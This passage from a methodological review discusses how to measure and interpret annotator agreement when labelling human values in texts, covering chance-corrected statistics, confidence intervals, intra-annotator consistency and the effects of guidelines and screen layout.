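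Pooled frequencies have a drawback too. Menzner and Leidner show that the overall figure is a weighted average of the kappas for the individual values, and that each value's weight is $2p(1-p)$. In the example of 100 sentences, the common value has a weight of 0.5 and the rare one has a weight of 0.095. Their combined kappa is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.095 \times 0.37}{0.5 + 0.095} = 0.80$$

A reader who sees only this 0.80 cannot tell that the annotators mostly disagreed about where the rare value occurs. The simple average of the two kappas is 0.62. Neither average replaces a table showing the frequency and agreement for each value, which takes up little space even for 19 values.

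### Passages and ratings

Annotators who highlight passages can choose the same value but disagree about where the passage begins and ends. In the ValuesML text about bus drivers, one annotator marked 15 words and another marked the same 15 plus 14 more. They also chose different values, but even their agreement on the passage alone depends on the measure. They shared 52% of the words that either of them marked. Their F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two lengths, was 0.68. If the text had 600 words and each word counted as a separate item, they would agree on 98% of the words, because both left most of the text unmarked.

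In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) recommend unitized alpha, a version of alpha for passages. It accounts for how much the passages overlap and, unlike F1, corrects for chance. Its four variants differ partly in whether unmarked text counts. A variant that ignores unmarked text can't show whether annotators notice the same passages, a limitation it shares with the ValuesML figures. Only one paper in their survey used unitized alpha, which they attribute to its being little known and complicated to calculate.

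Researchers often report a correlation for ratings, but it can be perfect even when two annotators never give the same rating. Suppose one annotator rates four posts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for benevolence, and another rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, although the second annotator is always two points higher. If alpha uses the squared difference between ratings as its distance, $D_o$ is 4, $D_e$ is 5.14 and alpha is only 0.22. Klie and colleagues suggest the intraclass correlation, which can also take such differences in level into account.

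The right measure depends on how the team will use the ratings. If the team only wants to rank the posts by benevolence, a constant gap of two points doesn't matter and the correlation is informative. If it will count every post rated 4 or higher as benevolent, the first annotator's ratings yield one such post and the second's yield three.

### Near misses on Schwartz's circle

Ordinary kappa penalises confusing tradition with conformity as heavily as confusing tradition with stimulation, though tradition and conformity are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Researchers can use alpha's distance function to give partial credit when annotators choose neighbouring values. Suppose two annotators each choose one main value for each of ten texts. They both choose conformity for two texts, tradition for two and stimulation for three. For the other three texts, one chooses conformity and the other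 chooses tradition. The 20 labels include 7 for conformity, 7 for tradition and 6 for stimulation.

If every disagreement counts as 1, then

$$D_o = \frac{3}{10} = 0.3, \qquad D_e = \frac{2(7\times7 + 7\times6 + 7\times6)}{20 \times 19} = 0.7, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 0.57$$

If the distance between conformity and tradition is 0.5 and the other distances remain 1, then

$$D_o = \frac{3 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.15, \qquad D_e = \frac{2(0.5\times7\times7 + 7\times6 + 7\times6)}{20 \times 19} = 0.571, \qquad \alpha = 0.74$$

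The weighting doesn't always raise alpha. If the three disagreements had been between tradition and stimulation, alpha would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.50, because the expected disagreement shrinks while the observed disagreement stays the same. Comparing the weighted and unweighted figures is therefore a quick way to find out whether annotators mainly confuse neighbouring values.

The weighted figure on its own is harder to interpret, as Artstein and Poesio warn. Using a distance of 0.2 instead of 0.5 would give the first example an alpha of 0.88, and Schwartz's theory defines which values are neighbours but not the numerical distance between them. A team could choose the distance that makes its data look good, so it should fix the distances before labelling starts. Partial credit also has to suit the study's purpose. Confusing tradition with conformity doesn't affect a comparison of conservation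 with openness to change, since both values belong to conservation, but it is a full error in a study of religious custom.

### Confidence intervals

Agreement is estimated from a sample, and for a rare value the estimate depends on very few sentences. In the example, each annotator marked five sentences for the rare value, and they had two in common. Kappa would have been 0.58 if they had had three in common and 0.16 if they had had one. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.77 for the rare value, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 for the common one. With 1,000 sentences in the same proportions, the interval for the rare value would narrow to between 0.24 and 0.49.

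Intervals can be wide for common labels too. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), pairs of coders judged whether articles dealt with uncertainty about economic policy, and about 61% of the articles did. One pair had a kappa of 0.47 on 40 articles (interval 0.16 to 0.73). Across all 120 articles, kappa was 0.74 (interval 0.60 to 0.85). PABAK (0.75) and AC1 (0.76) were nearly the same as kappa because the two labels were fairly balanced. In this study, the number of articles therefore mattered far more than the choice of statistic.

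Researchers can calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own items, allowing repeats, recalculate the statistic, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Menzner and Leidner add that the resampling has to match the structure of the study. Sentences from one article tend to resemble each other, for example, so a team that labelled whole articles should resample whole articles. Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula several statistics packages, including SPSS, use for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, and proposes a replacement.

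### What counts as good agreement

The most common thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named. He worked on content analysis, in which trained readers systematically code texts, and considered labels reliable if alpha was at least 0.8. Between 0.667 and 0.8, he allowed only tentative conclusions. According to Klie and colleagues, he later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.9. Landis and Koch's scale describes ranges of kappa in words, from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these ranges were arbitrary.

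Klie and colleagues find no theoretical basis for any of these limits, though Artstein and Poesio think, from experience, that datasets below Krippendorff's limits tend to be unreliable. But a limit that is reasonable on average can be much stricter for some values than for others. In the example of 100 sentences, the annotators could still reach 0.8 if they disagreed about ten sentences for the common value, but only if they disagreed about fewer than two for the rare value. Vach and Gerke also reject applying Landis and Koch's words to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same labels. The same objection applies to PABAK when one label dominates.

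Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, and 156 of those that used human annotators reported agreement. Of these, 52% gave the figure without interpreting it. Another 27% described it in their own words, sometimes calling values below 0.3 reasonable, and 16% cited a published scale. Only 5% compared the figure with earlier studies, though Klie and colleagues recommend this where a comparable dataset exists. One of the researchers labelled all the publications alone, with repeated checks, so there is no agreement figure for the survey's own categories, although it is easier to judge whether a paper comments on its kappa than whether a sentence expresses humility.

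Krippendorff's thresholds suit prescriptive guidelines better than descriptive ones. They are based on the assumption that annotators are interchangeable, so that any difference between them is a fault in the data. This is reasonable when annotators are applying Schwartz's definition of hedonism. Even then, the minimum acceptable agreement should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, which is greater for a study that ranks countries by their values than for a pilot of the guidelines.

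Under descriptive guidelines, a team that insisted on 0.8 would have to discard the questions on which opinion is most divided. It is more useful to ask whether another group of the same kind would give similar results. Test theory has a formula for this, known as Spearman–Brown. If $r$ is the agreement between single annotators and $n$ is the number of annotators whose answers the team averages, the reliability of the average is

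$$R_n = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the descriptive group had 20 members and a kappa of only 0.20. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.83, so a second group of 20 similar people would probably rank the posts in much the same order by the percentage who found them hateful. With three annotators per post, as is common in value projects, the formula gives 0.43. A survey can therefore be good despite a low kappa, provided that enough people answer and that they represent the population the team wants to describe.

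## How much annotators agree, and why they differ

Annotator agreement is below 0.667, the lower of Krippendorff's thresholds, in both large value datasets described so far, the arguments of Kiesel and colleagues and the ValuesML news texts. Agreement has mostly been no better in smaller projects, and in one it was barely above chance.

### Sixty-seven values for speeches about AI

*Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar's blog post for the University of Helsinki, describes a project on the values politicians express when they talk about AI. The team found no established list that suited the subject, since Schwartz's values don't include privacy or trustworthiness. It therefore compiled its own list of 67 values, including progress, accessibility, independence and wisdom.

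The team took 20 parliamentary speeches from each of seven groups (Danish, Finnish, Swedish, Slovenian, English, and Belgian in both Dutch and French) and kept only the sentences that mentioned AI. Colleagues working alone labelled each text with up to three values. They could also write "none", or "more_context" if the sentences gave too little information to judge.

Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator. The team measured agreement in both languages with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the Jaccard index. Kappa for the Finnish speeches was above 0.2, which counts as "fair", and every other figure was poor. Pretnar Žagar calls the results "abysmal", though twenty speeches per language give only a rough estimate.

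She blames the length of the list. With 67 values and up to three choices, there are 50,184 possible answers, so two people choosing at random would match exactly about 0.002% of the time. This figure matters less than it seems to, because kappa and alpha already allow for random matches. Two people who understood a speech in the same way could choose the same labels from a list of any length. The more likely problems with a long list are that it contains near-synonyms and that nobody can keep 67 values in mind.

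The team still planned to use the human labels as the standard for software, because it considered an approximation better than nothing. In five of the seven groups, each speech had only one annotator, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed.

### Reddit posts, energy policy and tweets

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, needed human labels to test software that detects Schwartz's ten values on Reddit. Few posts express any particular value, so a random sample would have been nearly useless. They therefore ran the software on 20,000 posts and comments and picked sets of three for each value: one the software rated very likely to express it, one in the middle and one very unlikely. Three annotators ranked 50 such sets by how closely the posts related to the value. The average rank correlation between annotators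 was 0.63, and they agreed more on security and universalism than on self-direction.

In a second test, two annotators judged whether each of 200 posts was positive, negative or neutral towards a value that the software had found in it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a label for every post, which could mean that the disagreements were mostly mistakes or that one person gave way.

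The lowest agreement figure comes from *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025). Five computer science students labelled 50 comments from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey, which Liscio and colleagues had used for Axies. The students used the 54 values of Kiesel and colleagues, which the researchers then merged into 20 categories. Fleiss' kappa was 0.014, so two students' labels for the same comment were hardly more alike than their labels for two different comments.

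These guidelines were descriptive and reminded the students that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. With such guidelines, a low kappa is not a failure in itself if enough people answer. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, Dobrinoiu and colleagues would have needed about 270 students per comment for the average answer to reach a reliability of 0.8.

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Hoover and colleagues published in 2020, is much larger. At least three trained annotators labelled each of about 35,000 tweets for ten categories of moral sentiment, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. Hoover and colleagues report both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK. Each category is absent from most tweets, so PABAK is much higher than kappa, and kappa is the better guide for someone collecting tweets about, say, loyalty.

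### Why the results cannot be ranked

| Dataset | Task | Values on the list | Annotators | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesel and colleagues | Yes or no for each value behind an argument | 54 | 3 crowdworkers per argument | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 |
| ValuesML | Mark passages in news and manifestos | 19 | Usually 2 researchers per text | Alpha, for passages both had marked | 0.486 |
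| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Choose one main value | 10 | 2 | Percentage agreement | 62.4% |
| Pretnar Žagar | Choose up to three values | 67 | More than one, in two languages | Kappa, alpha, Jaccard | One "fair", the rest poor |
| Borenstein and colleagues, ranking | Rank three posts for one value | 10 | 3 | Spearman correlation | 0.63 |
| Borenstein and colleagues, stance | Positive, negative or neutral towards a value | 10 | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.47 |
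| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | Choose any number of values | 54, merged into 20 | 5 students | Fleiss' kappa | 0.014 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Choose any number of categories | 10 | At least 3 per tweet | Fleiss' kappa and PABAK | PABAK much higher |

The figures in the last column are weak evidence that Reddit posts are easier to label than arguments, though Borenstein and colleagues encourage that conclusion a little by citing the 0.49 of Kiesel and colleagues in a footnote to their own 0.63. A rank correlation for three posts without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Two annotators who swap a pair of neighbouring posts every time still score 0.5, so 0.63 is only slightly better. Borenstein and colleagues had also chosen posts that their software rated as far apart, which should have made the ranking easier.

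The other rows have similar problems. The ValuesML figure leaves out passages that only one annotator marked. The stance test used posts in which software had already found the value, so the annotators seldom had to decide whether it was there. The 62.4% agreement isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with a kappa.

Two teams labelled comments from the Dutch energy survey and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, so their results come closest to a fair comparison. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average among the Axies crowdworkers and almost nil among the students, who used a longer list based on Schwartz. The annotators and the exact comments differed, but both results suggest that general values are hard to find in such short comments.

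### Causes of disagreement

Some texts support several readings. Pretnar Žagar gives an example from the British Parliament in 2017, when Kemi Badenoch asked colleagues who enjoy driving to think of people who hate it, for whom it is "a chore that eats into time better spent on other things". Badenoch might be defending efficiency, convenience or progress, while the colleagues might care about autonomy and safety. Both sides might even want independence, which the colleagues would get by not relying on AI and Badenoch by using it.

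Part of this disagreement comes from the guidelines, which evidently left open whether annotators should label only the speaker's own values or also those of the opponents she describes. One extra rule would settle that, but annotators could still disagree about whether Badenoch's complaint is about efficiency or convenience.

Annotators also disagree because some values are close in meaning, as those two are. Pretnar Žagar gives the example of compassion and empathy: if one annotator picks compassion and another picks empathy, it counts as a complete disagreement. Merging such values has helped less than one might expect. Alpha in ValuesML rose by only 0.06 when the team merged 19 values into ten, and the students in the energy study reached an alpha of only 0.014 after the researchers had merged 54 values into 20, so neighbouring values can't be the main problem in either dataset.

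Missing context is harder to measure. The parliamentary project probably removed some context by cutting speeches down to the sentences that mention AI, since a politician may give the reason for an opinion two sentences later. A "more_context" option at least lets annotators report the problem. Without one, they have to guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from other labels.

Annotators also differ in how readily they apply a label. One person in the parliamentary project abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a study of posts about mental illness, agreement on whether items were stigmatising fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, and the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%. Two people with rates of 66.7%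 and 24.7% can agree on at most 58% of items. Such differences in how readily people apply a label may have little to do with their values, and practice on shared examples could reduce them.

When annotators disagree, teams tend to suspect carelessness first. The energy study offers a rough check, because the same five students also labelled the topic of each comment, with a kappa of 0.51. They would not have reached that by clicking at random, but they could still have been less careful with the values, which are more tiring to label than a topic.

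Annotators may also disagree because they differ in culture and conviction. The broadest evidence concerns a related judgement, whether a sentence is offensive. For the D3CODE dataset, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2024) had more than 4,000 people from 21 countries rate about 4,500 sentences, and measured the raters' moral foundations. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and the differences were connected with the raters' moral values. Epstein and colleagues found a similar link for 8 of 19 values in social media posts, while the ValuesML team found only weak, unsystematic links among its trained experts.

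These links are correlations. People in different countries also differ in how well they know the slang and politics behind an online comment, and someone may miss an insult because they don't know the word, not because of their moral views. D3CODE also asked annotators for a moral reaction, which should depend on their own values. Those values should affect the labels less when annotators are asked which values a text expresses, at least if they answer that question.

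### Predicting which arguments people will disagree about

Homayounirad and colleagues tried to predict disagreement from the text of the arguments, which would be impossible if disagreements were mostly random slips. They used the arguments from Kiesel and colleagues and the later extension of that dataset. From these they took the individual labels of four annotators who had labelled many of the same arguments, for the eight values that annotators had chosen most often.

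The first method trained a model to imitate each annotator and flagged an argument whenever the imitations differed. Its best average F1 score was 0.36. The second method trained a model to predict disagreement directly, regardless of who disagreed, and reached 0.80 with a version of the language model Llama. Random guessing scored 0.51.

The gap between the two methods is probably smaller than it looks. For the second method, the researchers balanced their data by adding paraphrases of the rarer kind of argument, and the test set apparently included some of them. A program that guesses at random has a precision (the share of its alarms that are right) equal to the share of test cases that deserve an alarm, and this was between 0.51 and 0.55 for every value, although some values cause much more disagreement than others. The researchers couldn't balance the data this way for the first method,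 so it may have been tested on harder data. If paraphrases of one argument ended up in both the training and the test data, 0.80 is too high.

Even a much lower score would show that some disagreement has a pattern, but not that the arguments have several good readings. If one annotator accepts far-fetched reasons and the other three don't, software could predict disagreement by learning to recognise far-fetched reasons. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that what they call subjectivity may be mixed with noise. They suggest using the predictions to decide which arguments need more annotators, which makes sense whatever causes the disagreement.

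They also found that annotators agreed most on dependability, a form of benevolence, and least on achievement, societal security and the universalist concern for others. They argue that people interpret achievement more personally than universalism, which rests on widely shared principles. But agreement on both was only "fair" by Fleiss' kappa. Universalist concern was also the rarest of the eight values, and kappa tends to be lower for rare values, so its score may understate how carefully people labelled it.

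Dobrinoiu and colleagues had more success predicting individuals' labels. A language model given only a comment predicted a student's value labels with an average F1 of 0.22. When it was also given that student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for ten comments, the score rose to 0.35. This suggests that the students had their own ways of reading comments, even though the kappa for their value labels was close to zero. But any examples might have helped, so a stricter test would have the model predict one student's labels from another student's examples.

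### Does one person give the same answer twice?

These comparisons are all between different people. If an annotator would answer the same question differently two weeks later, their disagreement with a colleague is weak evidence of how the two differ.

Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same answer when they label an item again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported this intra-annotator agreement, over half of them on machine translation. Many of the 56 had people relabel items in the same session, when they might have remembered their first answer.

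Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 30 American crowdworkers, 16 of whom finished both rounds, two weeks apart. The workers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, none of which was about values. The two social tasks were to judge whether a text is offensive and whether its tone is positive, negative or neither. The two linguistic tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a word such as "it" refers to something (anaphora).

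| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

People changed about a quarter of their answers. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary items, because the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

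The last column is the interesting one. Suppose annotator $j$ says yes to a certain item with probability $p_j$ and annotator $k$ with probability $p_k$, and each answer is independent of the one before. Then

$$\underbrace{p_j(1-p_k)+p_k(1-p_j)}_{\text{the two disagree}} = \underbrace{p_j(1-p_j)+p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{average disagreement with oneself}} + (p_j-p_k)^2$$

Two people who would each label a sentence "tradition" 70% of the time will disagree 42% of the time, even though they have the same tendencies. Differences between people account only for disagreement beyond the rate at which they disagree with themselves. Across the experiment, people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. By this reckoning, more than three quarters of the disagreement would have occurred even if all 16 people had the same tendencies.

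A team therefore can't treat disagreement as a difference of values until it has measured how consistent its annotators are. The calculation is rough, and if some people remembered their first answers, the true share of disagreement due to inconsistency is even higher. Even a stable difference between two annotators can have a cause other than values, such as one of them misunderstanding the instructions. The largest gap in the table is for entailment, which researchers usually regard as an objective task, so values seem unlikely to explain it.

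Abercrombie and colleagues propose considering annotators' agreement with each other together with their agreement with themselves when they repeat an item. If annotators disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item probably invites different perspectives. If they disagree with both, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work. By their classification, 14.5% of the items showed the first pattern and 36.5% the second. Annotators who are inconsistent with themselves should rarely agree with each other, but they could if they all changed their minds in the same direction, for example after a public event such as the MeToo movement.

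The experiment didn't confirm this scheme. Two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and their categories weren't significantly related to either kind of agreement. However, this was a weak test of the scheme because the two researchers agreed little with each other (between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task).

Interpretive labels may be even less stable. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven plot functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

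The changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same sequence of functions but started it one step earlier or later than before. Shvets suggests that unstable labels on stable segments could help distinguish human annotation from a language model's, but one reader is weak evidence for that. The finding is more useful as a warning to people who highlight passages and then name values. Agreement about where a passage begins is little evidence that the same person would give it the same name later.

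### Repeated moral choices

Moral judgements about specific cases are somewhat steadier. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their number of dependants. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions recurred in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

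When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, participants departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time. On questions designed to divide opinion, they did so 5 to 10% of the time in the first study and 12 to 14% in the second. (The abstract's range of 10 to 18% is higher than these results for individual questions.) Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

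These rates are much lower than the quarter that Abercrombie and colleagues found, partly because the two studies count differently. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but two of their answers to the same question will differ 24% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. Leaving out quick answers made no real difference to stability, and on the divisive questions people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Misclicks were rare. When a window prompted participants in the second study to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature. People were least consistent when the two patients came out nearly equal under those weights.

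They also trained a separate model on each session's answers. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same choice for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, only 6.2 percentage points more than models of different people (73.4%). Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models of a simulated person who always followed one rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the models of different people used answers from all of each person's sessions.

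*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later, larger study, analysed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. About 1,000 others dropped out or failed attention checks. The people who remained were probably more conscientious than most, so the rates for an ordinary crowd may be higher.

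### A changed answer can be a changed mind

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median into more and less stable groups, so about half count as unstable by construction. The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and taken short cuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better record of their values. The less stable group kept changing the weight it gave to different features, and some of that variation may have been noise.

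The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, as Keswani and colleagues admit, but interviews can help. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should count. Another changed their view of weekly working hours after deciding that hours were a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Recording these changes as errors would favour the participants' less considered views, because they had thought of something new, not answered carelessly the first time.

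The order of a person's answers can also suggest why their answers vary, though the usual measures ignore it. One person might choose patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five, while another alternates between the two. Both make their most frequent choice 50% of the time, the lowest possible score for stability. But the first person probably changed their mind, while the second probably can't decide.

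Two rounds of labelling are too few to show whether someone changed their mind, because any change looks like a single switch. If a person labels the same item six times and gives each of two answers three times, only 2 of the 20 possible orders contain a single switch. That pattern would be reasonable evidence that one person had changed their mind, and good evidence of changed minds if many people showed it.

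Few annotation projects can run six rounds. A project with two could at least ask annotators why they changed a label. Some will make up a reason afterwards, but the answers are still useful because "I misread the sentence" and "I hadn't thought about the children" should be treated differently.

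## How guidance changes the values recorded

Annotators may also answer differently because the researchers have changed the question. Researchers measure this by giving different groups of annotators different guidance on the same items. In the Axies study, for example, crowdworkers labelled the same opinions using different value lists, and agreed with each other more when using some lists than others. Most other experiments of this kind test related judgements, such as whether a post is offensive, so they apply to values only by analogy.

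### Judging facts and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of finding out whether something breaks a rule. They invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowdworkers said whether each feature was present, without knowing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the three. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people from each group judged each one.

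The answers of people who only looked for features yielded more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. When each item was tested separately, the difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding a violation could harm a dog's owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large is only a bad description. Part of the gap may also be arithmetic, because a yes to any one of three features counted as a violation. If 10% of people say yes to each feature, independently of the others, 27% will count as having found a violation. The group that knew the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often, but this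 is weak evidence that they saw the items differently. They were giving reasons for a decision, and someone who had found no violation had little reason to tick anything.

Missing context doesn't explain the gap. A third group was told what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, before answering the questions about features. Their results still differed from those of the people who judged violations. In smaller checks, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did the order in which people judged the features and the violation.

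The same gap appeared in models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested how well they predicted direct judgements of violations. Models trained on the feature labels predicted too many violations. They lost about as much accuracy as models do when 20 to 40% of the training labels are corrupted, or when at least half of the data is discarded. This test favours models trained on direct judgements, since they learned from the same kind of label, but that is fair if the aim is to reproduce such judgements.

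Some value projects also calculate labels from narrower answers. Kiesel and colleagues, for example, turned answers about 54 values into 20 categories. One yes was enough to assign a category, so categories with more values had more chances to appear. The benefit of the doubt may matter less here, because a value label doesn't accuse anyone, but the number of values in a category can still affect how often it is recorded. A team could check for this effect by asking a second group directly about the categories for a few hundred texts.

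### Screen layout and question order

Even the arrangement of questions on a screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 American crowdworkers judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels per layout.

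| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

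Annotators applied each label least often when both questions were on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they answered yes less often to whichever question came second, perhaps because they were tired.

The researchers also compared the majority labels from different layouts. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Not all of this disagreement is due to layout, since two groups of three people would disagree about some tweets even if they used identical screens. Models trained on labels from different layouts agreed more closely about hate speech (0.75 to 0.84) than the labels did, so training probably averaged out some of the noise. The percentages in the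 table are better evidence of a layout effect because each is based on about 9,000 labels.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which people found more offensive language with one screen (40.0%) than with two (35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order). Asking about hate speech first instead of second raised the rate of hate speech labels from 39.3% to 46.6%. The same change in the later experiment raised it by only 1.4 points. A team therefore can't use a correction from published research and has to test its own screens.

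In a follow-up, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models with 12 versions of the task. A model's labels were very consistent when it repeated the same version (median kappa 0.91), but less so when the version changed (0.76). Reiter and colleagues also reanalysed the human labels. The rates in the table have a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with 5.6 to 5.7 for the models' rates across task versions. The model results don't replicate the effect on people, but they show a weakness of repeat labelling. Even if annotators give the same items identical labels twice on the same screen, the team won't know what labels another screen would have produced.

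The order of the items can matter too, because an annotator who has just given one text a label may be more or less likely to give the next text the same label. Shuffling the items spreads this effect across them, but shuffling isn't possible when annotators read whole articles, as they did for ValuesML.

### Examples and suggested labels

Annotators may imitate the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a word pattern, and about 60% of the collected questions had the same pattern. Some of the patterns, such as "what is", would be common in any set of questions, so a small experiment with ten people is more convincing, although they were graduate students in the field. When they saw no examples,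 38% of their questions about the length of events used the pattern "how long", compared with 68% when they saw examples.

Annotators have more room to imitate examples when they write questions than when they choose labels. For value labels, the greater danger is probably that examples narrow how annotators understand a definition. If every example of tradition in the guidelines is religious, annotators may miss tradition in a sentence about a family recipe. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. In a value project, the team could then also compare the labels of annotators who saw religious examples with the labels of those who didn't.

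A suggested label is more direct guidance than an example. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions from language models on 410 annotators, who produced over 7,000 labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident. People often adopted them, which significantly changed how common each label was. Language models also scored higher when evaluated against the resulting labels than against labels people had chosen without suggestions.

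Suggestions can also raise agreement between annotators without improving anyone's reading of the texts. In an invented example, two annotators working alone choose the same main value for 60% of texts, and each matches a language model's choice 60% of the time. Each then sees the model's suggestions and adopts them for a random half of the texts. They agree on all of the quarter where both adopt the suggestion and still agree on 60% of the rest, so their overall agreement rises to 70%. The ValuesML curators could have been influenced in a similar way, because they worked from the annotators' labels.

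### How ValuesML's rules shaped its labels

The ValuesML team didn't compare different guidelines, but its published results show the effects of some of its rules. Annotators learned to look for one dominant value in ambiguous sentences, and curators seldom kept more than one, so values rarely appear together. Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated how often one value appears in sentences that express another, relative to its overall frequency. Of the 56 pairs with enough data, 52 had a ratio below 1, which means that the two values appeared together less often than expected by chance.

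| Pair | Position on Schwartz's circle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition and conformity | Neighbours | 0.33 |
| Achievement and power | Neighbours | 0.47 |
| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbours | 0.68 |
| Stimulation and hedonism | Neighbours | 1.42 |
| Stimulation and conformity | Opposed | 0.27 |
| Achievement and universalism | Opposed | 0.43 |
| Self-direction and conformity | Opposed | 0.64 |
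| Self-direction and tradition | Opposed | 0.73 |

Scharfbillig and colleagues report ratios because the dominant-value rule kept the absolute numbers low. But ratios don't correct for the rule if it affects some pairs of values more than others, and it probably affects neighbouring values most. The sentence about the church wedding, for example, fits both tradition and conformity. An annotator who has to choose one leaves out a combination that Schwartz's theory predicts. This could explain why tradition appears with conformity less often than with self-direction, its opposite.

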